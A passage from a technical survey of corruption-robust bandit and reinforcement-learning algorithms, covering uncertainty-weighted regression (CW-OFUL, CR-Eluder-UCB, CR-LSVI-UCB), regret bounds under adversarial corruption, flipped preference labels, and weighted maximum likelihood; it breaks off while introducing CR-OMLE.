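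That is also about the most that a widened least-squares method can lose. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, errors c_i in the targets move the prediction at φ by at most u(s, a)·√(Σ c_i²). Summing this over K rounds gives regret of order C_rms, apart from factors of d. In the example, C_rms is √(1,000,000 × 100 × 4) = 20,000, which is almost exactly the regret. Wei and colleagues use this analysis for their efficient linear-MDP algorithm, whose bound is √K + C_rms.

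When every round offers the same finite set of actions, the learner can avoid the problem by repeating a suitable mix of actions so often that no single observation has much influence on the estimate. Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm for linear bandits works this way. In an MDP, the available features depend on the current state, so the learner cannot choose its data this way. An adversary that can alter transitions may even create the bad sequence itself, by sending the learner to states with large features in the same episodes where it falsifies the rewards.

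### Clipping large features

Wei and colleagues also achieved regret bounds with an additive dependence on C for linear contextual bandits and linear MDPs, without restricting the contexts or the form of the corruption. They adapted two existing algorithms, VOFUL for contextual bandits and VARLin for linear MDPs, which were designed to give regret bounds that shrink when the rewards have little noise. Both algorithms clip the features, which limits how much a single observation can count in the regression.

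In the one-dimensional example, suppose we cap each action's size at 0.01 when it multiplies the regression error. A false observation then contributes −0.01 to the numerator instead of −1. The hundred false observations contribute −1 in total, and 10,000 later rounds are enough to cancel them. Regret falls from 20,200 to about 400.

The right cap depends on the size of the later actions, which the learner does not know in advance. It also depends on the direction when there is more than one dimension, because an action can be large in one direction and small in another. The algorithm therefore has to test candidate parameters against many caps and directions at once. He et al. describe the resulting confidence set as an intersection of exponentially many sets. This set is not convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the most optimistic parameter in it.

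VOFUL's regret also scales poorly with d. It is of order d^{4.5}√K + d⁴C, compared with d√K for ordinary least squares on clean data. With d = 10 and K = 1,000,000, the first term alone is about 32 million, far more than the total reward, while d√K is 10,000.

The table compares the guarantees for linear MDPs at K = 1,000,000 with 100 completely corrupted episodes, showing only the dependence on K and C. The second row and the last three apply when C is unknown.

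| Algorithm | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Widened bonus, known budget | √K + C√K | 101,000 |
| SUPERVISED.C | C√K + C²√K | 10,100,000 |
| Algorithm for changing environments | √K + C^{1/3}K^{2/3} | 47,400 |
| Least squares under COBE | √K + C_rms | 11,000 |
| VARLin under COBE | √K + C | 1,100 |

VARLin showed that an additive bound is possible for linear MDPs. Wei and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve one with a reasonable dependence on d.

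### Weights that depend on uncertainty

He and colleagues answered both questions for linear contextual bandits in 2022. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL ("confidence-weighted OFUL"), keeps the optimistic least-squares method, known as OFUL, and adds one weight per observation. In round k the learner chooses the action x_k with the highest optimistic score, computes its uncertainty u_k = √(x_kᵀΛ⁻¹x_k) from the earlier data, and sets

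w_k = min{1, α/u_k}.

If an observation's uncertainty is below the threshold α, a parameter of the algorithm, its weight is 1. Otherwise, its weight is inversely proportional to the uncertainty. The weight multiplies the observation's squared error in every later regression, and it also appears in Λ, which becomes λI + Σ w_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The method limits the influence of every observation that could have moved the estimate a long way, whether or not the observation is corrupted. It does not try to detect corruption, since the weight does not depend on the reward.

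In the one-dimensional example, take λ = 1 and α = 1/C = 0.01. The first action has size 1 and uncertainty 1, so its weight is 0.01. The uncertainty falls slowly as data accumulate, and the hundredth observation gets a weight of about 0.015. The hundred false observations have a total weight of about 1.25 instead of 100, so Λ is about 2.25. A later action of size 0.01 then has an uncertainty of 0.01/1.5 = 0.0067, which is below the threshold α, so the later observations get full weight.

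The estimate becomes positive once 0.0001n exceeds 1.25, after about 12,500 later rounds. The learner loses 200 in the corrupted rounds and 250 afterwards, or about 450 in total. At the end of the run θ̂ is 0.97.

The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes of the later actions.

| Size of later actions | Later rounds with the wrong sign, unweighted | Total regret, unweighted | Later rounds with the wrong sign, weighted | Total regret, weighted |
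|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 74 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 740 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 999,900 | 20,200 | 12,500 | 450 |
| 0.001 | 999,900 | 2,200 | 999,900 | 2,200 |

The weights make no difference in the last row, because canceling even a total false weight of 1.25 takes 1,250,000 observations of size 0.001. With weights, the adversary's best choice is a size of about 0.0011, and the learner then loses about 2,400. This is a small multiple of √K + C, which equals 1,100, while the worst-case loss without weights was 20,200.

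The adversary gains nothing by waiting for the small actions, even though they have full weight. Changing 100 of their rewards by 2 moves the numerator by 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 2, while changing the first 100 rewards by 2 moves it by 0.0125 × 2 × 100 = 2.5. Without weights, the same changes move it by 2 and 200, so the adversary's advantage came almost entirely from corrupting large actions early.

### Why corruption costs order dC

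The regret bound follows from limiting both the error that corruption can cause in the estimate and the total uncertainty of the actions the learner chooses. The weights reduce this error but increase the total uncertainty.

Suppose the adversary changes the reward in round i by c_i, and let C be the sum of the |c_i|. The weighted estimate then contains the error Λ⁻¹ Σ w_i x_i c_i. He and colleagues measure it in the norm given by Λ, which expresses an error relative to how well the data determine each direction. In that norm the error is at most

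Σ |c_i| w_i √(x_iᵀΛ⁻¹x_i) ≤ αC.

The inequality holds because w_i is at most α/u_i, and later data can only reduce the uncertainty of x_i. Without weights, the same argument gives a bound of C/√λ. Random noise adds a term of order √d, as it does on clean data, so the total error is of order √d + αC. The bonus for an action is this total times the action's uncertainty. By the usual optimism argument, the regret in round k is at most twice the bonus, which is of order (√d + αC)u_k.

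The last step is to bound the sum of the u_k. Each observation multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + w_k u_k². Over the whole run the determinant can grow only to about (1 + K/λ)^d, so the sum of the terms w_k u_k², each capped at 1, is at most of order d, up to a logarithm. For observations with full weight, the sum of u_k² is therefore at most of order d, and the sum of u_k is at most of order √(dK) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For observations with reduced weight, w_k u_k = α, so w_k u_k² = αu_k and the sum of u_k is at most of order d/α.

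Multiplying the two quantities gives

(√d + αC)(√(dK) + d/α) = d√K + αC√(dK) + d^{3/2}/α + dC.

Setting α = √d/C makes the second term equal to the first and the third equal to the fourth, so the regret is of order d√K + dC. If C = 0, the threshold is infinite, every weight is 1, and the algorithm is ordinary OFUL.

The four terms have a much larger sum when the threshold α is too high or too low. For d = 1, C = 100 and K = 1,000,000, the sum is 2,200 at the recommended value of α = 0.01. It rises to about 101,000 at α = 1, because the weights barely reduce the effect of the corruption, and to about 11,000 at α = 0.0001, because the learner discounts so much of its data that it learns slowly.

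The same proof gives a bound that depends on Δ, the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best action and another action in any round. If twice the bonus is below Δ, the learner must have chosen the best action, so only rounds with a larger bonus add to the regret. The regret is of order d²/Δ + dC.

No algorithm can improve on d√K + dC by more than logarithmic factors, even if it knows C. The first term is unavoidable on clean data, and Bogunovic and colleagues proved that a post-action adversary can force the second. Di and Gu cite He and colleagues' bound as the one that matches these limits for linear bandits with a fixed reward vector. The bound is less sharp when the corruption consists of true rewards that differ from a linear function by at most ζ in every round. C can then be as large as ζK and CW-OFUL's second term becomes dζK, whereas other algorithms achieve √d·ζK.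 He and colleagues left open whether one algorithm can be optimal for both this case and general corruption.

### Choosing the threshold without knowing C

The threshold depends on C, so a learner that does not know C must use a guess C̄ instead. If the guess is at least C, CW-OFUL's regret is of order d√K + dC̄. If the guess is too low, only the trivial bound of order K holds. Setting C̄ = √K keeps regret at order d√K, the same as without corruption, for any C up to √K.

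Against a post-action adversary, no learner with near-optimal clean regret can do better than this fixed guess. The proof by He and colleagues extends the two-action argument of Bogunovic and colleagues to d actions with separate rewards. In the clean problem, one action gives a reward of 1/4 and the others give 1/8. Suppose d = 10, K = 1,000,000 and the learner guarantees expected regret of at most R = 10,000 on clean problems. Each wrong choice adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 80,000 wrong choices on average. There are nine wrong actions, so the learner chooses at least one of them no more than 8,889 times on average. With probability at least 1/2, it chooses that action fewer than 17,778 times.

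In a second problem, this neglected action has a true reward of 3/8, the highest of any action. Whenever the learner takes it, the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8, which uses 1/4 of a unit of its budget. The learner sees the same rewards as in the clean problem and behaves the same way. With a budget of about 4,444, the adversary can do this 17,778 times. With probability at least 1/2, the learner takes the action fewer times than that and loses at least 1/8 in each of the remaining 982,222 rounds, or about 122,800 in total.

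The budget here is 4R/(d − 1), which is of order √K for the best possible R. The divisor is d − 1 because the adversary can hide whichever action the learner tries least.

A learner can tolerate more corruption if it accepts higher regret on clean data. With C̄ = 10,000 in the same problem, CW-OFUL's regret bound is about 110,000 for any corruption up to 10,000. The lower bound implies that no algorithm with clean regret of that size can tolerate much more corruption, so choosing C̄ = R/d is optimal up to logarithms, whatever clean regret R the learner accepts.

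This limit does not apply against a pre-action adversary. The learner can run several copies of CW-OFUL under COBE, each with a different guess for C, and achieve regret d√K + dC without knowing C. Here C is the larger, pre-action measure of corruption.

### From bandits to linear MDPs

CW-OFUL handles only one-step problems, but its weights also work for least-squares value iteration. The regression target is r_i + V̄_{h+1}(s′_i), whose expected value in the nominal MDP is linear in the features. Corrupting the reward or the transition changes that expected value, and the change plays the role of c_i in the bandit. A false next state can change the target by up to H, and a false reward by up to 1.

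One step of the bandit proof does not apply directly to MDPs. The regression target contains the learner's own value function, whose bonus now depends on the weights of all earlier observations. The error bound has to hold for every such function, so the weights must not make the set of possible value functions too large. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* for a broad family of function classes that includes linear ones. When C is known, corruption adds a term to their regret bound for MDPs instead of multiplying √K, and the algorithm is efficient whenever the weighted regression is.

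The limit for unknown C applies to linear MDPs as well, since a linear bandit is a linear MDP with one step.

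## Uncertainty weighting for general function classes

Least squares works with any set of candidate functions, not only linear ones, so a learner could fit a kernel method or a neural network to the same targets, reward plus estimated next value. But the proof for uncertainty weights in the linear case relied on the determinant of a d × d matrix, and a general function class has no such matrix. In 2023, Ye and colleagues replaced this argument and proved the first regret bound for MDPs with general function approximation in which corruption is added to √K instead of multiplying it.

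### Covering number and eluder dimension

Let F be a class of functions that assign a number between 0 and 1 to each input z. The input is a state-action pair in an MDP and a context-action pair in a contextual bandit.

The covering number 𝒩 of F at accuracy γ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F is within γ of one of them at every input. Its logarithm acts like a count of parameters. For linear functions of d features, ln 𝒩 is of order d, up to a logarithm of 1/γ. Confidence sets widen as ln 𝒩 grows, because a bound on random error has to hold for all 𝒩 functions at once.

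The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how many inputs the learner may have to try. Fix an accuracy ε. An input z depends on earlier inputs z_1, …, z_n if every two functions f and g in F with

√(Σ_i (f(z_i) − g(z_i))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(z) − g(z)| ≤ ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no input depends on the inputs before it, at accuracy ε or at some larger accuracy that is the same for the whole sequence. It counts how many times a new input can separate functions that all the earlier inputs left together.

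Suppose a learner has 1,001 actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. Of the other 1,000, at most one gives 1 and the rest give 0. There are 1,001 possible reward functions, so ln 𝒩 is at most ln 1,001, or about 6.9. The eluder dimension is 1,000, because the function where none of these 1,000 actions gives 1 and the function where action 700 does differ only at action 700, so a learner can't tell them apart even after trying every other action.

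The class of all constant functions is also infinite, but 500 of its members cover it to within 0.001, so ln 𝒩 is 6.2. Its eluder dimension is 1, since a constant function's value at any one input determines its value everywhere. The previous class has nearly the same ln 𝒩 but requires a thousand times as much exploration.

Linear functions of d features have an eluder dimension of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. So do generalised linear functions, which apply a fixed increasing function to a linear one. Quadratic functions of d features have an eluder dimension of order d². For a table with a separate value for each state-action pair, the eluder dimension is the number of pairs.

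### GOLF under COBE

Wei and colleagues had already proved a regret bound of order √K + C_rms for general function classes by running COBE with GOLF as the base learner. This combination does not need to know the amount of corruption. GOLF is an algorithm for MDPs with a low Bellman-eluder dimension. This dimension applies the eluder idea to Bellman errors, the differences between a guessed value function and its own Bellman update. GOLF keeps every guess whose Bellman errors on past data are small, and follows the guess with the highest value at the start of the episode. Nobody knows an efficient way to find that guess in general.

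COBE can use C_rms because this measure shrinks in the same proportion as C when a copy runs in only some of the episodes. A copy that runs with probability a gets about aK episodes and a share a of the total squared corruption, so its own C_rms is about √(aK · aΣc_k²) = a·C_rms. Random variation around this value is larger than for C and adds a term of order c_max√K to the regret. This term makes little difference to a bound that already contains √K, but it means G-COBE loses its gap-dependent guarantee.

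The result's weakness is its dependence on C_rms, which grows as the adversary concentrates its budget in fewer episodes. If the adversary uses one unit of corruption in each of C episodes, C_rms is exactly √(CK), or 10,000 for K = 1,000,000 and C = 100. Wei and colleagues left open whether a bound of √K + C is possible for this family of MDPs.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Consider a contextual bandit whose nominal reward function f⋆ belongs to F. An optimistic learner fits the function f̂ in F with the smallest squared error on past rewards, and keeps a confidence set of all functions f with

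Σ_i (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))² ≤ β².

On clean data, this set contains f⋆ with high probability if β² is of order ln 𝒩. If the adversary changes the reward in round i by c_i, the proof must also account for the sum of |f⋆(z_i) − f̂(z_i)| · |c_i|, which can be as large as C, so β² must be of order C + ln 𝒩. The regret is then of order √(dim · K · (C + ln 𝒩)), where dim is the eluder dimension, so C is multiplied by K inside the root.

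Ye and colleagues avoid this by weighting each observation, as CW-OFUL does. They define the uncertainty of an input z as the largest value, over all f in the confidence set, of

|f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ_i w_i (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))²).

The numerator is the disagreement between f and f̂ at z, and the denominator is their disagreement on the weighted past data. The ratio is large when some function fits the past almost as f̂ does but makes a different prediction at z. For linear functions it is the familiar √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), apart from a small difference in how λ enters. Writing u_k for the uncertainty of the input in round k, the weight is again

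w_k = min{1, α/u_k}.

Their bandit algorithm, CR-Eluder-UCB, repeats four steps in every round:

1. Fit f̂ by weighted least squares, choosing only among functions in the previous confidence set.
2. Keep the functions in that set whose weighted squared disagreement with f̂ is at most β².
3. Find the function and action with the highest predicted reward in the current context, and take that action.
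4. Observe the reward, and compute the new observation's weight from its uncertainty alone.

The settings are λ = ln 𝒩 and α = √(ln 𝒩)/C. In the example with 1,001 actions and C = 100, α is about 0.026 and the uncertainty of an untried risky action is about 0.38. The first observation of such an action therefore gets a weight of 0.07.

With these weights, β no longer has to grow with C. The definition of w_i implies that w_i |f(z_i) − f̂_i(z_i)| is at most α√(λ + β²) for every f in the confidence set of round i, where f̂_i is the fit at that time. Later confidence sets are subsets of earlier ones, so the set of round i contains both f⋆ and the current fit f̂. The bound applies to both, so by the triangle inequality w_i |f⋆(z_i) − f̂(z_i)| is at most 2α√(λ + β²). The corruption sum is then at most 2αC√(λ + β²). Since αC = √(ln 𝒩), a radius β of order √(ln 𝒩) is enough, which is the same order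 as without corruption.

### Adding up uncertainties without a matrix

The rest of the proof has the same structure as for CW-OFUL. Let Σ be the sum of the terms w_k u_k², each capped at 1. Observations with full weight add at most order β√(KΣ) to the regret. Observations with reduced weight satisfy w_k u_k = α, so they add at most order (β/α)Σ, which is CΣ. The last step is to show that Σ is of order dim.

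Without weights, this is a standard property of the eluder dimension. It also holds with weights for linear functions, because multiplying a feature vector by √w_k only makes it shorter, and the determinant argument works for any vectors of length at most 1. In a general class, scaling the functions at one input by √w_k can produce functions that aren't in F, and the eluder dimension of F doesn't apply to them.

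Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping observations with similar weights. For each observation, let f be the function that attains the maximum in u_k, and let x be its disagreement with f̂ at the new input. One group contains the observations with x² between 1/2 and 1, the next those with x² between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to λ/K. The observations with x² below λ/K add at most 1 to Σ in total.

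Within a group, all the weights are equal up to a constant factor. The denominator of u_k is at least √λ = √(ln 𝒩) and, because f belongs to the confidence set, at most a constant multiple of it. A disagreement of size x therefore gets a weight of about min{1, ln 𝒩/(Cx)}. With ln 𝒩 = 6.9 and C = 100, this is 0.07 for x = 1, 0.28 for x = 0.25 and 1 for any x below 0.07. In w_k u_k², the new observation's weight is in the numerator and the earlier observations' weights are in the denominator, so they cancel within a group.

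The proof then sorts each group into bins. It takes the observations in order and puts each one into the first bin whose contents it does not depend on. By the definition of the eluder dimension, no bin can hold more than dim observations. An observation in bin j depends on the contents of each of the j − 1 earlier bins, so two functions that disagree by x at this observation must have a total squared disagreement of order x² in each of those bins. This makes the denominator of w_k u_k² large enough that the term is at most of order 1/j. Summing over the bins gives dim · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is dim times a logarithm. The number of groups contributes another logarithmic factor.

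The two logarithms are large for runs of ordinary length. With K = 1,000,000 and ln 𝒩 = 6.9, the lemma's limit on Σ is at least 1,380 times the eluder dimension. The resulting regret bound for contextual bandits is

√(K · dim · ln 𝒩) + C · dim,

up to these factors. For linear functions both dim and ln 𝒩 are of order d, which gives d√K + dC, the same as for CW-OFUL and the best possible rate.

For some classes, no algorithm can avoid the factor dim in the corruption term. The argument behind the CSA lower bound for tabular MDPs also applies to the example with 1,001 actions. A post-action adversary can hide the good action, so the learner has to try each of the 1,000 risky actions more than C times.

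### Value iteration with a bonus at every step

The version for MDPs, CR-LSVI-UCB, has a function class F_h for each step h and scales rewards so that an episode pays at most 1. It follows least-squares value iteration, but at each step it fits a function f̂_h from F_h to the targets by weighted least squares, and sets

Q̄_h(s, a) = min{1, f̂_h(s, a) + β b_h(s, a)}.

The bonus b_h(s, a) is the uncertainty of the pair (s, a) at step h, and the minimum truncates value estimates that are too high for any policy to achieve. The learner follows the greedy policy for the whole episode, then computes one weight for each step of the trajectory.

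GOLF is optimistic only about the value at the start of the episode, so it must search over combinations of functions for all H steps. CR-LSVI-UCB instead adds a bonus at every step, so it can handle one step at a time.

The adversary may alter rewards and transitions after seeing the learner's action. Ye and colleagues measure corruption by how much it changes the Bellman update at the state-action pair the learner visited, using the value function V that makes this change largest. Their C bounds the sum of these changes over episodes, separately for each step h. Wei and colleagues use the worst state-action pair in the whole MDP and multiply by H, so the same corruption counts for at most 1/H as much under Ye and colleagues' definition.

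### Limiting the number of possible bonuses

The targets contain V̄_{h+1}, which the learner computed from the same past episodes. As in the linear case, the error bound must therefore hold for every V̄_{h+1} that could arise, so ln 𝒩 has to account for the possible bonuses as well as the functions in F_h and F_{h+1}. A d × d matrix determines the bonus in a linear MDP, but in a general class the bonus is the solution of a maximisation over the entire history, which may contain K inputs with K different weights. The number of possible bonuses could be so large that the bound becomes useless.

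The matrix argument extends to some classes. Suppose every function in F_h is an inner product with a feature vector that may have infinitely many coordinates, as in kernel methods. The effective dimension at accuracy ε is the smallest number of coordinates we can keep so that the squares of the rest sum to at most ε at every input. If the square of the j-th coordinate is at most 2^{−j}, 20 coordinates are enough for ε = 10^{−6}. The proof requires a much smaller ε, but each halving adds only one coordinate. The past data affect the bonus only through a matrix on these coordinates, so the logarithm of the number of bonuses is on the order of the effective dimension squared.

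When F_h has no such representation, Ye and colleagues compute the bonus from a small sample of the history, called a core set. They adapt a method that Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang developed for clean data. The sensitivity of a past input is the largest share it can contribute to the total weighted disagreement between any two functions. The algorithm keeps inputs with high sensitivity and samples the rest at lower rates. The sensitivities add up to at most order dim, by the same grouping argument as before, so the core set has few distinct members. With high probability, the original bonus is at most √2 times the one computed from the core set.

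With the core set, the logarithm of the number of bonuses becomes of order dim · ln 𝒩 times the logarithm of a covering number for the state-action pairs, and this covering number must be finite. The √K term in the regret then grows in proportion to the eluder dimension instead of its square root. For a linear MDP, the term would be d²√K instead of d^{3/2}√K.

### The MDP bound and its assumptions

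If dim now stands for the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps, and 𝒩 also counts the bonuses, the regret of CR-LSVI-UCB is of order

√(K · H · dim · ln 𝒩) + C · dim.

In a linear MDP, dim is of order Hd and ln 𝒩 is of order d², so the bound is Hd^{3/2}√K + HdC. The first term is the bound for ordinary least-squares value iteration on clean data. With d = 10, H = 2, K = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the two terms are about 63,000 and 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the total reward available is 1,000,000. The corresponding terms for VARLin, whose bound is also additive in C, are 63 million and 2 million.

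The theorem requires completeness, meaning that the nominal Bellman update of any function with values between 0 and 1 must belong to F_h. Linear MDPs have this property by construction, but neural network classes generally aren't guaranteed to have it. An error in the class can be counted as corruption, since the definition of C covers both tampered updates and updates that F_h can't represent. But if the error is 0.001 in every episode, C is 0.001K. With dim = 20, the corruption term is then 0.02K, or 2% of the total reward available, and this share doesn't shrink as K grows.

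Ye and colleagues call the algorithm efficient whenever the weighted regression is, and they treat the regression as an oracle, a routine that the learner can call. Computing the uncertainty also requires maximising over functions in the confidence set. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, use a ratio of nearly the same form to measure how well one distribution of actions informs the learner about another. They point out that, for general classes, computing even one value of this ratio requires solving a nonconcave problem, which can take a lot of computation. The efficiency claim is therefore safest for classes where the maximum has a formula, such as linear ones.

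Ye and colleagues also measure regret on the corrupted environment, so C has to bound the corruption along every possible sequence of actions. If regret is measured on the nominal environment, C only needs to count corruption at the state-action pairs the learner visited.

### Unknown budgets and COBE

As with CW-OFUL, a learner that doesn't know C can set α as if C were √K. The regret is then of order √K for every C up to √K, and only the trivial bound holds for larger C. This guarantee is close to the best possible against a post-action adversary.

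Against a pre-action adversary, Ye and colleagues can use CR-LSVI-UCB as the base learner in COBE because its regret bound has the form COBE requires. The combination achieves regret of order √K + C without needing C as an input, where C is the larger, pre-action measure of corruption.

The table shows the bounds for K = 1,000,000 when the adversary adds one unit of corruption in each of C episodes. It omits factors other than K and C.

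| C | GOLF under COBE | CR-LSVI-UCB with the guess 1,000 | CR-LSVI-UCB under COBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 32,600 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |

Only the middle column also applies to a post-action adversary.

These results answer the question that Wei and colleagues left open, but only for classes with a low eluder dimension. Some MDPs have a low Bellman-eluder dimension even though their function class has a high eluder dimension. For those, Ye and colleagues' theorem gives no useful bound, but the bound with C_rms still applies.

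### Fewer regressions, with C inside the root

CR-Eluder-UCB fits a new function in every round. Qin and Zhang's contextual bandit algorithm, OE2D, needs only about 20 fits in a million rounds. It divides the run into epochs that double in length and fits a function once per epoch, by ordinary least squares on the previous epoch's data. In each round it chooses a probability distribution over actions that has low regret according to the fitted function and provides enough data about the alternatives. It uses neither optimism nor a confidence set, so it doesn't need a low eluder dimension. Its main guarantee assumes the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, but Qin and Zhang also prove a weaker bound for contexts whose distribution shifts mildly over time.

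On clean data the regret is of order √(D · K · ln|F|) for a finite class F. D describes the difficulty of exploring within a single context. It equals the number of actions if they have nothing in common, and d if rewards are linear in d features. If an adversary corrupts the rewards in at most C rounds, the bound becomes

√(D · K · (C + ln|F|)).

This bound has the same form as the one for optimistic least squares without weights, for a similar reason. In an epoch of n rounds, C false rewards can increase the average squared error of the fit by order C/n, on top of the usual (ln|F|)/n. The regret of an epoch is about n√(D × error), so C is added to ln|F| inside the square root.

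Which bound is smaller depends on the function class. With d = 10 linear features, K = 1,000,000 and C = 100, Ye and colleagues' bound is about 11,000 and Qin and Zhang's is about 33,000. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 unrelated contexts with ten actions each, and exactly one action in each context gives a reward of 1. D is still 10, but ln|F| is about 2,300 and the eluder dimension is 9,000, because what the learner finds out in one context doesn't help in another. Qin and Zhang's bound is then about 155,000, while Ye and colleagues' bound exceeds 5 million and is vacuous.

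### Flipped preference labels

Uncertainty weights also work when the corrupted data are human judgments. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that never sees numerical rewards. After each episode, a person compares the learner's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory and reports which is better. The probability of each answer depends on the difference in total reward, which is linear in d known features. An adversary sees each true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to C answers in K episodes. The learner knows C.

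The learner uses the weight from CW-OFUL, computed from the uncertainty of the feature difference between the two trajectories. It applies the weights to a likelihood instead of a squared error because the answers are binary. It sets each weight before the answer arrives, so C flipped answers can increase the radius of its confidence set by only a limited amount.

The objective is the average return in the worst fraction τ of trajectories, known as conditional value-at-risk. If the transitions are known, the regret is of order

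(d/κ)√(K/τ) + dC/(κτ),

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. For τ = 1 the objective is the ordinary expected return and the bound is d√K + dC, apart from κ. For τ = 0.2, the corruption term is five times larger and the first term only 2.2 times larger. A single bad trajectory can count up to 1/τ times as much as in an ordinary average, and an adversary can aim its flips at such trajectories, while random errors are spread over all of them. If the learner also has to discover tabular transitions, which the adversary can't alter, the regret increases by order (H/τ)(SA + S√(AK)).

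Ye and colleagues report no simulations, so Ni and Lai's are the best available evidence on how uncertainty weights perform online. Their test MDP has two steps and two reward features. The learner picks one of nine options, which lead to four possible outcomes with different probabilities. The adversary chooses which answers to flip using one of four rules. Ni and Lai compared their method with a version that gives every observation full weight and widens its confidence set to cover C flips. They ran ten paired trials of 6,000 episodes with τ = 0.2 and C = 20.

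| Transitions | Mean regret with weights | Mean regret without weights |
|---|---|---|
| known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| unknown | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

The ranges cover the four attacks. The weights cut regret by about half with known transitions and by about 40% with unknown ones. With known transitions, the weighted method did better in all ten trials under every attack. The true parameters stayed inside both methods' confidence sets throughout.

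The experiment does not test corrupted transitions or nonlinear functions. Its third method ignores corruption and uses the ordinary, narrower confidence set. This method sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods over these 6,000 episodes because it explored less. However, with known transitions and 80 flips, its confidence set excluded the true reward parameter at some point in every trial, so its guarantee failed.

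## Weighted likelihood for learned transition models

CR-LSVI-UCB estimates how much reward an action leads to without learning which states it leads to. A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them. It usually chooses the candidate model that gives the observed next states the highest probability, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. UCBVI is a special case because it uses observed frequencies, which are the maximum-likelihood estimate when every transition function is a candidate. In 2024, Ye and colleagues gave a corruption-robust version of this method for general classes of models. It again uses uncertainty weights but needs a stricter measure of corruption.

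### A few improbable observations

The log-likelihood of a model m is the sum of ln p_m(s′ | s, a) over all observed transitions. The logarithm has no lower bound, so a single transition to which m assigns a probability near zero can outweigh many that it predicts well.

Suppose there are only two candidate models for going left from *start*. Model A, which is correct, gives *poor* a very small probability, and model B gives it 0.05. The table shows how many of 1,000 observed next states must be *poor* before each method ranks B above A.

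| Probability of *poor* under A | Maximum likelihood | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 26 |
| 0.00000001 | 4 | 26 |
| 0 | 1 | 26 |

If A assigns *poor* a probability of 0.0001, each *poor* favours B by ln 500, or about 6.2, in log-likelihood, and each *good* favours A by only 0.051. One false transition therefore cancels about 121 true ones. Least squares compares the observed frequency of *poor* with each model's prediction, so it switches to B only when the frequency passes the midpoint, about 0.025.

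The problem comes from restricting the candidates. If every distribution were a candidate, nine false transitions would move the estimate only to 0.009. *Rho-estimators for Shape Restricted Density Estimation* (Baraud and Birgé, 2015) gives a similar example in which the candidates are uniform distributions on intervals from 0 to some limit of at most 10. Nearly all the data lie between 0 and 1, but each of n observations has a 1/n chance of lying between 9 and 10. With probability about 0.63, at least one observation lies there, and the maximum-likelihood interval then extends past 9. The paper's remedy is to replace the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, so that no single observation can determine the estimate.

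### Limits on the models and the adversary

Ye and colleagues keep the logarithm and instead restrict the candidates and the adversary. They assume that each candidate's probability for a next state is within a factor of B of the nominal model's. A single observation can then change the log-likelihood ratio between a candidate and the nominal model by at most ln B. In the second row of the table B is 500, and the last row violates the assumption.

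When a post-action adversary changes the nominal probabilities p to p_k, the corruption is the largest relative change at the pair the learner visited, as in the earlier example,

c_k = max over s′ of |p_k(s′ | s, a)/p(s′ | s, a) − 1|,

and C bounds the sum of the c_k over episodes, separately for each step h. The adversary can't send the learner to a state that has nominal probability zero.

This measure assigns the most corruption to the attacks that damage a likelihood fit most. Raising the probability of *poor* from 0.0001 to 1 adds 9,999, so the nine false transitions in the second row add about 90,000. Under the measure for CR-LSVI-UCB, which uses the absolute change in the Bellman update, they add about 9. A bound of √K + C is therefore much weaker under the first measure when the adversary alters rare transitions. For moderate probabilities, the two measures differ only by a constant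 factor.

### Weights from total variation

The total variation distance TV between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, and it replaces the difference between two value functions in the earlier definition of uncertainty. Let m̂ be the current maximum-likelihood model, and write TV_i(m, m̂) for the distance between the two models' predictions at past observation i. The uncertainty u of a new state-action pair is the largest value, over all models m in the confidence set, of

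TV(m, m̂) / √(λ + Σ_i w_i TV_i(m, m̂)²),

where TV(m, m̂) is the distance at the new pair. The weight is again min{1, α/u}, with λ = ln |𝓜| and α = ln B · √(ln |𝓜|)/C for a class of |𝓜| models. The weight multiplies the observation's log-probability.

The weights have little effect in the example with models A and B, because every observation comes from the same state-action pair and gets nearly the same weight. They help when some pairs distinguish the models much better than others. Suppose the correct model gives *good* a probability of 0.75 in one state and 0.505 in another, while a second model gives it 0.25 and 0.495. The learner visits the first state in episodes 1 to 1,000, and the adversary swaps the outcome probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 each time. All later episodes are clean, and the learner visits the second state in each. Each swap triples one probability, a relative change of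 2, so C is 2,000.

On average, each false observation favours the wrong model by 0.55, while each later observation favours the correct model by only 0.0002. Without weights, the wrong model leads by about 549 after the attack, and reversing this lead takes about 2.7 million clean episodes. With weights, the first false observation has a weight of 0.0008 and all 1,000 have a total weight of 0.81, so the wrong model leads by about 0.45. The later observations have weights between 0.04 and 0.05, and about 49,000 of them reverse the lead.

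### Planning with the most optimistic model

The algorithm, CR-OMLE ("corruption-robust optimistic MLE"), adds these weights to OMLE. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*, had shown that OMLE can learn a wide range of problems from a polynomial number of samples, including many in which the learner sees only part of the state. CR-OMLE applies to fully observed MDPs with known rewards, and repeats four steps in every episode:

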